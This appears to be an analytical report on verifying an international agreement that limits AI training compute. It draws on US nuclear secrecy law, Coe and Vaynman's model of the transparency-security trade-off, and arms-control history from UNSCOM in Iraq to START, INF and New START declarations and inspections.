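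Most classified information becomes secret when an official decides it should be, but an idea that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone has it, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". This applies even if the person works for a private company or a university and has never seen a government document. Courts have rarely tested the doctrine. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, and no higher court ruled on the principle.

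Information that is born secret can later be declassified. A 1954 revision of the act allowed the government to share nuclear data with industry and to declassify whatever it could release without "undue risk". Officials have released a good deal since then, and Mark and Scher list the verification of arms control treaties among the purposes for which the act permits release. The rules for exchanges with other countries are stricter. The 1954 text forbids these exchanges until effective and enforceable international safeguards exist, except where the act authorises them. A law on AI that copied this ban without the exception would prevent verification altogether, because states would have to share information to build the safeguards.

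The Defense Department marks off a narrower category within Restricted Data called Critical Nuclear Weapon Design Information. It consists of Secret or Top Secret data that reveal how a thermonuclear or implosion-type fission weapon works, or the design of its components. Only people with a specific need and a special briefing may see it. The definition leaves out the systems that arm, fuze and fire the weapon, the parts that wear out, and the total quantities of fissile, fusion and high-explosive material of each type. Soldiers have to set, test or replace some of these items. These items may still be secret, but more people can work with them.

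The last exclusion suggests how a state could divide its AI secrets. A person can learn something about a warhead from the amount of plutonium in it without learning how to build one. Total training compute is similar, and it is the number that the reference agreement limits. A government could put the training code and weights in an inner category and the operation counts in an outer one that treaty inspectors may see.

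### Could weights be born secret?

Restricted Data covers private research, so a similar category could include AI weights even if they were privately owned. No existing law creates such a category for AI. Mark and Scher, who favour restricting AI research this way, conclude that US agencies have no authority to classify private AI research and that Congress would have to grant it explicitly. Courts now expect a clear statement from Congress before an agency acts on a question this significant.

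The First Amendment's protection of free speech would be a further obstacle, though less for weights than for ideas. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. He won, but the appeals court distinguished between code that people read and code that only instructs a machine, and the case never reached the Supreme Court. Mark and Scher infer that the amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. A ban on publishing research would be a prior restraint (censorship in advance), so the government would have to show that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat.

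US law may make it easier for the government to keep a model's weights secret than its training recipe, though the recipe may be more useful to a rival. A company can still keep its recipe secret through contracts with its employees. But the government would struggle to stop a researcher elsewhere who works out the same method from publishing it.

Congress would also have difficulty defining which model weights are secret. A law can describe a nuclear weapon by what it is made of and how it explodes. But a dangerous model's weights are the same kind of file as a harmless model's, so Congress would have to set a threshold for compute or ability. A compute threshold gets out of date as training methods improve. An ability threshold requires a test that developers cannot run until the model exists, so the weights could hardly be secret from birth when nobody would yet know whether they met the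 definition.

Secrecy is also harder to impose on a commercial product. The US government is the only lawful customer for an American warhead, whereas Anthropic says that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it had to withdraw. A state could classify the weights and still let the public use the model, just as anyone may use satellite navigation without seeing the satellite's design. But every engineer with access to the weights would then need a security clearance. The June order caused similar disruption, because Anthropic's foreign staff could not lawfully use the company's best models until the exemption came. Full nuclear-style secrecy is more plausible for a few models that a government holds back from sale than for the commercial market.

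### What a government can promise inspectors

Suppose the reference agreement is in force, and the evidence suggests that the company in the example has trained a larger model than it declared. The joint secretariat asks for managed access, and the US government agrees, but the company might refuse. The treaty binds the United States, so the government needs a domestic law that requires the company to admit inspectors. Congress passed such a law for chemical plants in 1998 to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that law, international inspectors may enter a private plant if the owner consents or, failing that, if a judge issues a warrant.

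A leak could also cost the government money. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property under the Constitution, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses one after promising to keep it confidential. If Chinese members of the secretariat took the company's training methods, the company might well sue its own government. A treaty that lets inspectors see less would reduce this liability as well as the security risk.

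Getting developers' consent would be simpler. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the other companies that signed a White House accord on AI safety in September have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This shows that developers will accept some outside scrutiny when they can choose who does it. Beijing would not be satisfied with an auditor that the company picks and pays, but the two states could agree on a list of auditors for each company to choose from.

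Export law is probably the smallest of the obstacles, since the department that demands a licence can also grant one. Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted named organisations and their foreign employees, and a similar letter could exempt the secretariat's staff. A president can grant or revoke such an exemption quickly, so inspectors who depend on one could lose their access in the middle of a dispute. A statute would be more reliable but would take longer. If Congress had put AI weights under something like the Atomic Energy Act, no letter would be enough.

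The power to classify also creates a loophole. A state that wanted to hide a training run could add classified documents to the data, or buy the model before the inspectors arrived, and then refuse access on national security grounds. The agreement would have to cover every run above the threshold, regardless of who owns the model or what the data contain, and the parties would have to agree beforehand how inspectors check a run whose contents they are not allowed to see.

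## The trade-off between transparency and security

Inspectors checking a training run will usually learn other things too. Better access makes it harder for the host to cheat, but it also helps a rival learn how to attack or outdo the host. Political scientists call this the transparency-security trade-off. According to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), every agreement with monitoring involves this trade-off, though its severity varies.

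*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) gives the fullest account of this trade-off. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals who can foresee how an arms race will end could agree on that result and save the money. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation for their failure to do so, that each side fears secret cheating, is incomplete, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. They set out to explain why states refuse to do this.

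### A deal without inspectors

In the model, states A and B bargain over a dispute in repeated rounds. Each round, A either proposes a division of what is in dispute or starts a conflict, which could be a war, sanctions or an arms race. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to admit inspectors and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict. After accepting, B can secretly pay to try to arm itself. If the attempt succeeds, A finds out at once and has to offer B more from then on, because B would now do better in a conflict. If it fails, A may or may not notice.

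Under an arms control deal, B refrains from arming and A rewards it with better offers. If A catches B cheating, both go back to acting as they would without a deal. Suppose that B admits no inspectors, so A has to rely on satellites, spies and other national technical means. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is then possible if and only if

δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[WnB − VpB].

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
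|---|---|---|
| δ | How much a payoff in the next round counts compared with one now | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one round of arming succeeds | 0.1 |
| τc | Chance that A detects a failed attempt while B is closed to inspectors | To be found |
| S | Joint gain from the deal, compared with what A and B would get if it broke down | 1 |
| k | Cost to B of one round of arming | 0.05 |
| WnB | What a conflict is worth to B once it is newly armed | 3.5 more than VpB |
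| VpB | What B can expect after A catches it and the deal ends | 3.5 less than WnB |

The right-hand side measures B's temptation to cheat. B gains 3.5 if its arming succeeds, which has a probability of 0.1. The gain comes one round later, so it is discounted by a factor of 0.9, giving an expected value of 0.9 × 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.315. Subtracting the cost of 0.05 leaves 0.265.

The left-hand side is what B risks by arming. The most A can offer B as a reward for complying is the whole joint gain, since A would be better off without the deal if it offered more. B loses the reward if its attempt to arm succeeds, because A then knows about it, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. With these values, the left-hand side is 0.09 + 0.81τc. For this to reach 0.265, τc must be at least 0.175 ÷ 0.81, or about 0.22.

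So A can deter B even though it would miss nearly four out of five failed attempts, because B would probably need several rounds to succeed and A could detect it in any of them. If B kept trying, A would have about a two-in-three chance of catching it before it succeeded. Deterrence gets harder when arming is quicker. If λ were 0.2 and everything else stayed the same, the probability of detection would have to reach 0.56. Deterrence also gets harder when successful cheating brings a larger advantage. Coe and Vaynman give the example of nuclear disarmament, where a few hidden weapons matter much more if the limit is zero than if it is a hundred.

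Both effects are bad for an AI agreement. A battleship took years to build, but a state that already has 10,000 suitable chips could finish the example training run in three months.

### How exposure can close a deal

Suppose that A's satellites and spies give it only a 0.1 chance of detecting an attempt by B to arm. A deal without inspectors is then impossible, but B could raise the chance by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman prove that if the inspectors learned only whether B was arming, some level of inspection short of perfect would always make a deal possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

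Real inspectors learn more than that. They may see how B guards its bases or which of its weapons work badly, and A can use this in a conflict. The model therefore gives conflict a different value when B is open to inspectors, WoA for A and WoB for B. If WoA is higher than what A would get without a deal, A would punish cheating by attacking while B is exposed. This changes S and VpB in the detection condition above, which otherwise stays the same with the inspectors' detection rate, τo, in place of τc. A deal must also satisfy an exposure condition:

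1 + δWoA − k + δ[λWnB + (1 − λ)VcB] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The right-hand side is the total value of the dispute. Each round is worth 1, so with δ at 0.9 all the rounds together are worth 10. The 1 on the left is the current round, which A and B have already divided. δWoA is what A could get by turning on B in the next round, using what the inspectors saw. The remaining terms are what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly, where VcB is B's value without a deal. If the amounts A and B could each get by breaking the deal add up to more than 10, no division of the 10 will keep both in it.

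The example also assumes that conflict is worth 8 to A and 1 to B when B is closed, with the remaining 1 destroyed. A newly armed B would get 4.5. With these values and no deal, A would start a conflict rather than wait for B to arm. Now suppose B admits inspectors who would detect an attempt to arm half the time.

| What the inspectors learn | Conflict value to A | Conflict value to B | Detection needed | Left side of exposure condition | Is a deal possible? |
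|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether B is arming | 8 | 1 | 0.22 | 9.4 | Yes |
| Some military secrets | 8.5 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 9.8 | Yes |
| Many military secrets | 9 | 0 | 0.33 | 10.3 | No |

In the bottom row, the inspectors are easily good enough to deter cheating, but the deal still fails because A would rather exploit what it has learned than comply. Raising the detection rate from 0.5 to 1 would not help, since that rate does not appear in the exposure condition. If inspectors need more access to raise it, granting that access could even move a workable deal from the middle row to the bottom one.

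The obstacle to a deal is that A cannot credibly promise to ignore what its inspectors see. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that both arm and inspect. This version is closer to an agreement between the United States and China, and in it there is no deal if the trade-off is too severe for either state.

The argument that AI limits cannot be verified depends on the assumption that every inspection belongs in the bottom row. The model allows for the other rows, but a government cannot use it to determine which row it is in, because nobody can measure what a conflict would be worth to a real state before and after an inspection. Coe and Vaynman therefore looked for historical evidence of how governments had judged the danger.

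### Iraq and the UN inspectors

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Resolution 687 put the burden of proof on Iraq and tied the lifting of economic sanctions to its compliance, according to the Arms Control Association. The new United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected Iraq together with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

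Iraq cheated at first, hiding most of its biological weapons programme and parts of its nuclear programme for years. These came to light only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. American intelligence had also failed to see how far the nuclear programme had advanced before the war. The American government therefore had good reason to think that it could not rely on satellites and spies, and that Iraq could rearm quickly because it still had its experts.

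By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, though Saddam planned to resume them once the sanctions ended. To prove the suspension, he would have had to open his presidential palaces, which were large and numerous enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the programmes. Opening them could have endangered him, because he lived in the palaces and the office was also responsible for protecting him.

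The United States was secretly helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams and, according to Coe and Vaynman, reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. An inspector looking for documents in a palace could also learn how Saddam's guards worked and how to get past them. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. In recordings captured later, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

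Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide. Some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might also be worried about his safety, but they had little influence. In 2002 the American conclusion that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons rested almost entirely on presumption. The lack of evidence reassured nobody because Iraq had been so good at concealment.

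UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. Ritter (2000), in *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*, recounts that the Security Council created a successor a year later, but efforts to resume inspections were still deadlocked in mid-2000. Inspectors returned only in November 2002, four months before the American-led invasion. Iraq turned out to have no weapons of mass destruction.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections, and that this would have prevented the war. The second conclusion is doubtful, because the invasion went ahead even though the inspectors who returned in 2002 had found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Saddam also had reason to doubt that the United States would let the Security Council lift the sanctions while he was in power, whatever he showed the inspectors. But the recordings and the pattern of obstruction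 are strong evidence that fear of espionage limited what he would let inspectors see.

A state with no violation to hide may still refuse inspectors, and its rival may take the refusal as a sign of guilt. Under the reference agreement, this could happen at any data centre that also does intelligence work. Iraq is also a warning about the joint secretariat that would run the inspections. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state complied, but American intelligence infiltrated UNSCOM, a United Nations body. A secretariat run equally by Washington and Beijing would at least give each side a chance to watch the other's staff, which Iraq could not do with UNSCOM.

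### Warships, aircraft and bare cupboards

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 did not provide for inspections and did not need them. A battleship was huge, took years to build and usually stood in an open yard, so the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear about a new one.

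Aircraft were different because factories that built airliners could quickly switch to bombers. Land forces could also expand fast, since conscription gave a country many trained men who were civilians in peacetime. Limits on either would have required inspections. Britain and France thought the inspections imposed on Germany after 1919 had worked, but Britain did not want them at home. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and inspectors would have shown the French how little the promise was worth. The United States feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

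Britain wanted to hide its weakness. A government that has fallen behind in AI might resist an inventory of its chips for the same reason, even if it has no secret training run or valuable methods to protect.

### Three inspections or seven

During the Cold War, the superpowers made few agreements, and most of them relied on what each side could observe for itself. Both sides understood the trade-off between transparency and security early. In 1951, the CIA estimated which side would learn more from mutual inspections. It expected the Soviet Union to learn a great deal about atomic research, and the United States to learn more about general conditions because it knew so little about Soviet society.

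The failed talks of early 1963 fit the model well. The two sides had agreed on inspections in principle, but Moscow offered three inspections of suspected underground tests a year and Washington asked for seven. Moscow had long maintained that compulsory inspections would amount to espionage. According to a secret American paper from the same year, the Soviet leadership was mainly worried that inspections would reveal targets and so help the United States destroy Soviet forces in a first strike, and it also disliked having a foreign authority on its territory. In 1959, the Soviet Union had accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had few military secrets to lose.

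A difference of a few inspections can determine whether a state is deterred from cheating. Suppose seismologists cannot explain 20 tremors a year, and one of them is a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 15 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 35 per cent chance. If deterrence required a 22 per cent chance of detection, as in the example above, seven inspections would be enough but three would not. The actual offers were not based on such a calculation.

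The next attempt to limit missiles, in 1964, ended in the same way. The United States proposed a freeze on missile numbers with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their factories either. Coe and Vaynman mention other inspections that Washington proposed but would not have accepted itself, because it was confident that Moscow would refuse. By 1972, when the two governments signed SALT I, satellites had improved so much that neither needed inspections. Satellites could count launchers but not the missiles inside them, so the negotiators limited launchers.

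The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a clear case of negotiators reducing this trade-off. It banned missiles that travelled on mobile launchers and could evade satellite detection. The Reagan administration at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to visit American plants working on stealth technology. Critics called the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have opened even the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA advised giving up inspections altogether. The final treaty allowed short-notice visits to listed sites and permanent monitoring at the gates of one factory on each side.

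Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the danger of inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The politicians overruled him. Eduard Shevardnadze, then foreign minister, later wrote that the resistance to inspections had basically been meant to hide weaknesses. Some disclosures that officials describe as threats to national security may damage only their own reputations.

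The INF case is valuable because the records show leaders reassessing the risk before they signed. Elsewhere, calling the trade-off mild because a deal was made, or severe because one wasn't, would make the theory impossible to refute. Coe and Vaynman also point out that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. This shows how much was at stake, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

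### Other reasons for failure

Many earlier scholars blamed domestic politics for the dispute over monitoring. In Washington, sceptics of arms control demanded more monitoring than Moscow would accept, and supporters could not get a treaty through without the sceptics. Coe and Vaynman reply that the dispute persisted only because monitoring was dangerous. If it had been harmless, both governments could have allowed as many inspections as the sceptics wanted. This argument holds for sceptics who were worried about cheating, but some opposed arms control as such and would have found another objection. Domestic politics also influences how severe a government thinks the trade-off is, as the Politburo meeting shows, because an estimate of what inspectors might learn depends on whether the generals or the foreign ministry writes it.

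Another explanation is that states use arms control to gain an advantage. Some historians argue that the United States preferred to limit the weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead, and that belief in nuclear superiority made American leaders less willing to negotiate. Coe and Vaynman answer that a state which expects to come out ahead should still prefer an agreement that reflects its lead, because it can then secure its advantage using fewer resources. But this requires the two sides to agree on who is ahead, and Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that both know what a conflict would be worth to each of them. In the example, A expects 8 from a conflict and B expects 1, which leaves 1 of the total 10 to share. If B overrated its chances and expected 2.5, the total would be 10.5, and no agreement could satisfy both. Washington and Beijing could easily both expect to win the AI race, and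 no inspection method would solve that problem.

In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former senior Pentagon official, argues that Russia and China want to overturn the existing order while the United States wants to preserve it, so they have no common interest in restraint. In his view, agreements are possible only between friends, who do not need them. He points out that the largest Soviet build-up of missiles able to destroy American forces came after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, and that Russia's violation of the INF Treaty led the United States to leave it.

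The violations are a serious objection to trusting treaties, but hostile aims alone do not rule out a deal. In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states that want exactly opposite things can still gain by avoiding the losses of war or the expense of arming. The naval treaties restrained rivals for more than a decade, and the INF Treaty eliminated a class of missiles before it collapsed. Trachtenberg's view is more persuasive when a state thinks a race will bring it lasting dominance and be worth the sacrifices. Verification cannot create a common interest, so a failure to agree on AI would not by itself prove that inspections were too revealing.

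### Why some technologies are harder to inspect

The severity of the trade-off also depends on what the agreement limits. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and found that two properties mattered.

One factor in how much access inspectors need is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether the military and civilian versions are made differently, how states deploy them, and how quickly one can become the other. Inspectors need closer access when the two are hard to tell apart.

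The other property is integration, or how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology are likely to see secrets unrelated to the inspection. The two properties combine as follows.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: agreements with few or no inspections |
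| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970: almost no agreements |

The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so verifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required inspectors inside nuclear facilities. States could accept them because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's armed forces. West German officials worried about industrial espionage by Soviet inspectors, but they also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

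A technology's military and civilian uses can become easier to tell apart over time. In the early 1960s, space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The military missiles later moved into hardened silos, which were easy to distinguish from space centres. Vaynman and Volpe think this change made missile limits easier to agree on, independently of the better satellites that Vaynman emphasised in her earlier work with Coe. The two explanations are compatible, but the one based on silos is more encouraging because states can sometimes choose to make their activities easier to tell apart.

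Biotechnology is one of the most difficult cases. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector has to know what is inside it and why. The surrounding plant may contain many valuable commercial processes unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the weapons without setting up inspections. Its members later spent years negotiating a protocol to add them, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would still endanger business secrets and work on defences against biological attack.

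According to a history of the Soviet biological weapons programme cited by Coe and Vaynman, the United States already opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, chiefly to keep its own biodefence work secret. It did so even though it had just discovered how enormous the Soviet programme was. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), the War on the Rocks article that supplied the reference agreement, notes that governments also quarrelled over export controls, so secrecy was not the only cause of the failure. The nature of biotechnology made agreement harder but not impossible.

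### Where AI training clusters belong

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join biotechnology in the worst group. They argue that military and civilian AI will look alike from the outside, and that an inspector could tell them apart only by examining the code, which might reveal secrets about many other systems. They recommend regulating how states use AI rather than what AI they possess. Their claim about AI is a forecast, because the 24 technologies they studied are all weapons or vehicles that carry weapons. They deliberately excluded technologies that only play a supporting role. They also discuss military AI systems rather than the computing used for training.

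Daley puts training clusters between missiles and biotechnology. A cluster is far easier to find than a fermenter, and its chips come from a supply chain with few producers, but it is as hard to tell from outside what a cluster is being used for at any given time as it is for a fermenter.

The distinction between military and civilian use matters less for the reference agreement than Vaynman and Volpe's scheme suggests, because every training run above the threshold must be declared, whatever its purpose. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option for the interwar powers, which could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, so that nobody would have had to tell a lorry from an army transport. The cost to their economies would have been absurd. A duty to declare large training runs would cost much less, since companies could still carry them out. Inspectors would still have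 to distinguish training from running models for customers, and one large run from many small ones.

The more serious problem is that commercial and military AI work are integrated. The same cluster may run commercial products one week and intelligence analysis the next. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* lists three partnerships that put advanced models into military tools: Anduril with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin with Meta. An inspector at a leading company's data centre could therefore see both business and military secrets.

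States could try to separate the sites they open to inspectors from the sites where they keep secrets, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did. It gave inspectors extensive access to reactors and centrifuge plants but not to military bases, where Iran had more to hide. Two governments could likewise open their commercial data centres and keep military ones closed. But making nuclear material requires special plants, while a military data centre with enough ordinary AI chips can carry out the same training run as a commercial one. The closed sites would have to be small, or the inspecting state would need some other way to limit what those sites could compute.

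### Separating the proof from the secret

AI clusters will always hold other secrets, so monitoring would have to be filterable. Daley wants both the technology and the inspecting institution to separate proof of compliance from everything else. A promise to ignore irrelevant information would not be enough, as Iraq's experience with UNSCOM shows. In the model, a perfect filter would raise the chance of detection without making conflict more attractive to the inspecting state, so the deal would stay in the top row of the table.

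The INF Treaty had a filter of this kind. The Soviet factory under permanent monitoring made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage was identical to that of the banned SS-20 but whose second stage was a different size. American engineers built an X-ray device that measured the second stage inside its closed canister, so inspectors could identify the missile without seeing the rest of its design. The Americans explained the technology to Soviet experts during the negotiations, but the Soviets later complained that the device was recording images several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

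For a declared training run, inspectors can need as little as a single number, in the example 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or a yes if the run matched its declaration. The raw records behind that number reveal much more. If each of the 10,000 chips reported its activity once an hour, a run of 7.5 million seconds would produce about 21 million readings. A rival could use them to learn when the run stalled, how often chips failed and how quickly the engineers recovered. A filter would add up the readings inside the data centre and release only the total, though an analyst who combined enough totals could still learn something from them.

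Both states can trust the total only if they trust the equipment that calculates it. If the inspected state supplies the equipment, it could rig the result. If the inspecting state supplies it, the equipment could secretly record more than it reports. Both states would need to examine the device before it was installed and be sure that nobody had changed it afterwards. The INF negotiators had to solve this problem for an X-ray machine at a factory gate. A filter for AI would have to work inside the computers that hold the secrets, and its software would be far harder for either side to examine completely. Even a perfect filter would miss any chips that the inspectors didn't know about.

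## Registries and declarations, from nuclear weapons to AI

Inspectors start with what the inspected state has told them. A declaration is a state's formal statement of what it has or does, and a registry is a list of declared items that the state keeps up to date. For AI, the items might be chips, data centres, training runs or models. A state can disclose that an item exists, how many there are, where each one is and what it contains, but it may find some of these much easier to disclose than others. For decades Washington and Moscow told each other how many long-range missiles they had and where they based them, but no treaty between them ever required either side to reveal how many warheads it had in storage, how a warhead worked or where its submarines were at sea.

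### From ten lines to a hundred pages

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear forces, in June 1979. In an accompanying ten-line table, the Soviet Union gave the United States official figures on its own strategic forces for the first time. The table listed 1,398 Soviet launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and 1,054 American ones, but not their locations. According to an account published by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States neither needed these figures to verify the treaty nor relied on them, because it used satellites and other national technical means. The figures were useful for checking whether both sides were applying the treaty's categories in the same way. The treaty never entered into force, since Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

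A first exchange of AI data could be useful for the same reason. Washington and Beijing would have to agree, for example, on whether later runs that reward a model for correct answers count towards the original run's total. They could find such disagreements by comparing lists before either side accused the other of cheating.

START I, which the two governments signed in 1991, required far more. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* explains that the two sides exchanged data on the number, type and location of their missiles, launchers, bombers and support equipment before they signed. Each then had to send a full update every six months and report any change within five days. Under the US Department of State's *Notification Protocol*, each report of a change had to give the number and type of the items, their location and the date. Locations were accurate to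 the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, according to the department's *Annex J*. A minute of latitude is just under two kilometres, so the coordinates were precise enough to find a base.

Neither side had to accept the other's figures as correct, so each could challenge an entry later. Some entries were awkward for the state that made them. The Soviet Union declared 37 fixed test launchers although the treaty would allow only 25, so it committed itself to destroying 12. Other entries were mistakes, such as an American one that mixed up the names of two versions of a Soviet bomber. An AI registry would have many more mistakes, because a large data centre constantly replaces failed chips. Checkers would need a way to correct errors without treating each one as a breach.

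START I also required a unique identifier on every missile built for a mobile launcher. *Annex 6*, the Department of State's text on identifiers, defines it as a non-repeating production number that the inspected state applies using its own technology. An inspector who finds a missile with an unlisted number, or two missiles with the same number, has evidence of a violation without opening them. New START, the 2010 successor, extended identifiers to all the long-range missiles and heavy bombers it covered. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* adds that the two sides also exchanged lists of how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and inspectors could check these lists by choosing a missile at short notice.

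The public saw much less of the declared nuclear data than the rival government did. Under New START, either side could publish certain totals, but coordinates, identifiers and site diagrams stayed confidential unless both agreed to release them. An AI registry would need similar rules, because a company's competitors would be as interested in its entries as a foreign government would be.

### Missiles and submarines that have to hide

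Missile silos cannot move and satellites can see them, so a state gives away little by declaring where they are. But mobile missiles and submarines survive a surprise attack only if the attacker cannot find them. Both governments had reason to let the other side keep these weapons hidden, since a state that fears losing its missiles may be tempted to fire them first.

START I therefore limited where mobile missiles could be kept without revealing where they were on a given day. According to the US Department of State's *START Treaty*, up to ten road-mobile launchers shared a restricted area of no more than five square kilometres, and the buildings there could not hold more launchers than the state had declared. A deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometres, slightly smaller than England, surrounded it. A rival could count the launchers in the restricted area but could not tell where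 the others were in the deployment area. After a large dispersal exercise, inspectors could visit the base and check that the launchers there, plus those still away, did not exceed the declared number. The treaty banned concealment that would impede satellite monitoring, but exempted the usual cover and concealment at missile bases and deployment areas.

Each side declared its submarines, their missiles and their home bases. It listed submarines at their home bases even when they were under repair, to keep the shipyards outside the treaty. The American analysis of the treaty data gives two reasons for accepting this limit on access: the navy could not adequately protect sensitive technology from inspectors in a shipyard, and satellites could generally keep track of submarines anyway.

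The table summarises what the United States and Russia disclosed to each other under New START.

| Item | How many | Where | What it contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Yes | Yes | Type and number of warheads |
| Mobile missiles | Yes | Home base, not position in the field | Type and number of warheads |
| Missile submarines | Yes | Home port, not position at sea | Type and number of missiles and their warheads |
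| Warheads in storage | No | No | No |

What the two states disclosed about contents stopped at types and numbers. Neither state had to explain how its warheads worked.

For AI, a data centre's location is usually easier to disclose than its contents, which are the more valuable secret. A large commercial data centre is as visible as a missile silo, and its owner may well advertise it. A government might still want to hide a military cluster that an enemy could bomb.

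### Listening to missile tests

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground. Telemetry can help a rival work out how much the missile carries and how many warheads it releases. It can also reveal how well the missile works, so both sides wanted to encrypt their own telemetry and read the other's.

SALT II prohibited encrypting telemetry from missile tests only when it would impede verification. This rule was weak because only the testing state knew what it had hidden. START I was stricter, requiring the testing state to broadcast all the measurements it took on board, without encryption, jamming or narrow beams that others could not pick up, and then hand over recordings. The state could still encrypt data, or store them in a capsule to recover later, on up to eleven flights a year. A flight on which it did both counted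 as two. New START required only that the parties exchange data on an equal number of launches, at most five a year. That treaty did not limit the weight a missile could carry, so verifiers needed telemetry less.

Inspectors can use training logs as evidence, but competitors can also learn from them, as with missile telemetry. Negotiators would do better to copy the precise list of duties in START I than the vague rule in SALT II. But copying the quota of secret flights would be dangerous, because a flight test only produces information about a missile, while a secret training run produces the model itself.

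### What ended with New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026) describes what the treaty provided when it was working. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. The two sides exchanged about 2,000 notifications a year, nearly all of them classified. Every six months they also exchanged a complete set of data that would fill about 100 pages. Each had promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, a promise that lapsed with the treaty.

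Much of this had already stopped. Inspections paused during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020, Russia refused to resume them in 2022, and in 2023 it stopped sending data. Satellites could still monitor silos, submarines and bombers effectively, but they were a poor substitute for inspectors in counting the warheads on each missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. In September 2025 Moscow offered to respect the main limits for another year, without verification, and apparently received no formal answer. No replacement was under active negotiation when the treaty expired, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026).

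For more than a decade, two nuclear rivals gave each other a nearly current account of their strategic forces, which shows that some states will accept such exposure. But one of them could stop the exchange at will, and this would be a bigger problem for AI verification. A list of silos stays mostly accurate for some years after the updates end, but a list of AI chips would go out of date much faster because companies keep buying new ones.

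### Counting warheads without a map

If a future treaty limited all nuclear warheads, including those in storage, inspectors might need to count small objects whose positions the host wants to keep secret. The obvious method is to tag each warhead, but *Verifying Deep Reductions in the Nuclear Arsenals* notes that hosts may reject ordinary tags over concerns about safety and intrusiveness.

Around 1990, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, worked on the "buddy tag", which stays near a warhead without touching it. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* revives the idea and describes how it would work. If a treaty allows 1,000 warheads, the host receives 1,000 tags and must keep one with each warhead, but it does not have to say where they are. Inspectors then choose a site at short notice. If the site holds 40 warheads, the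 host must produce 40 tags without delay. Each tag contains a motion sensor, a clock and a memory, so inspectors can confirm that nobody brought it to the site after they announced their visit.

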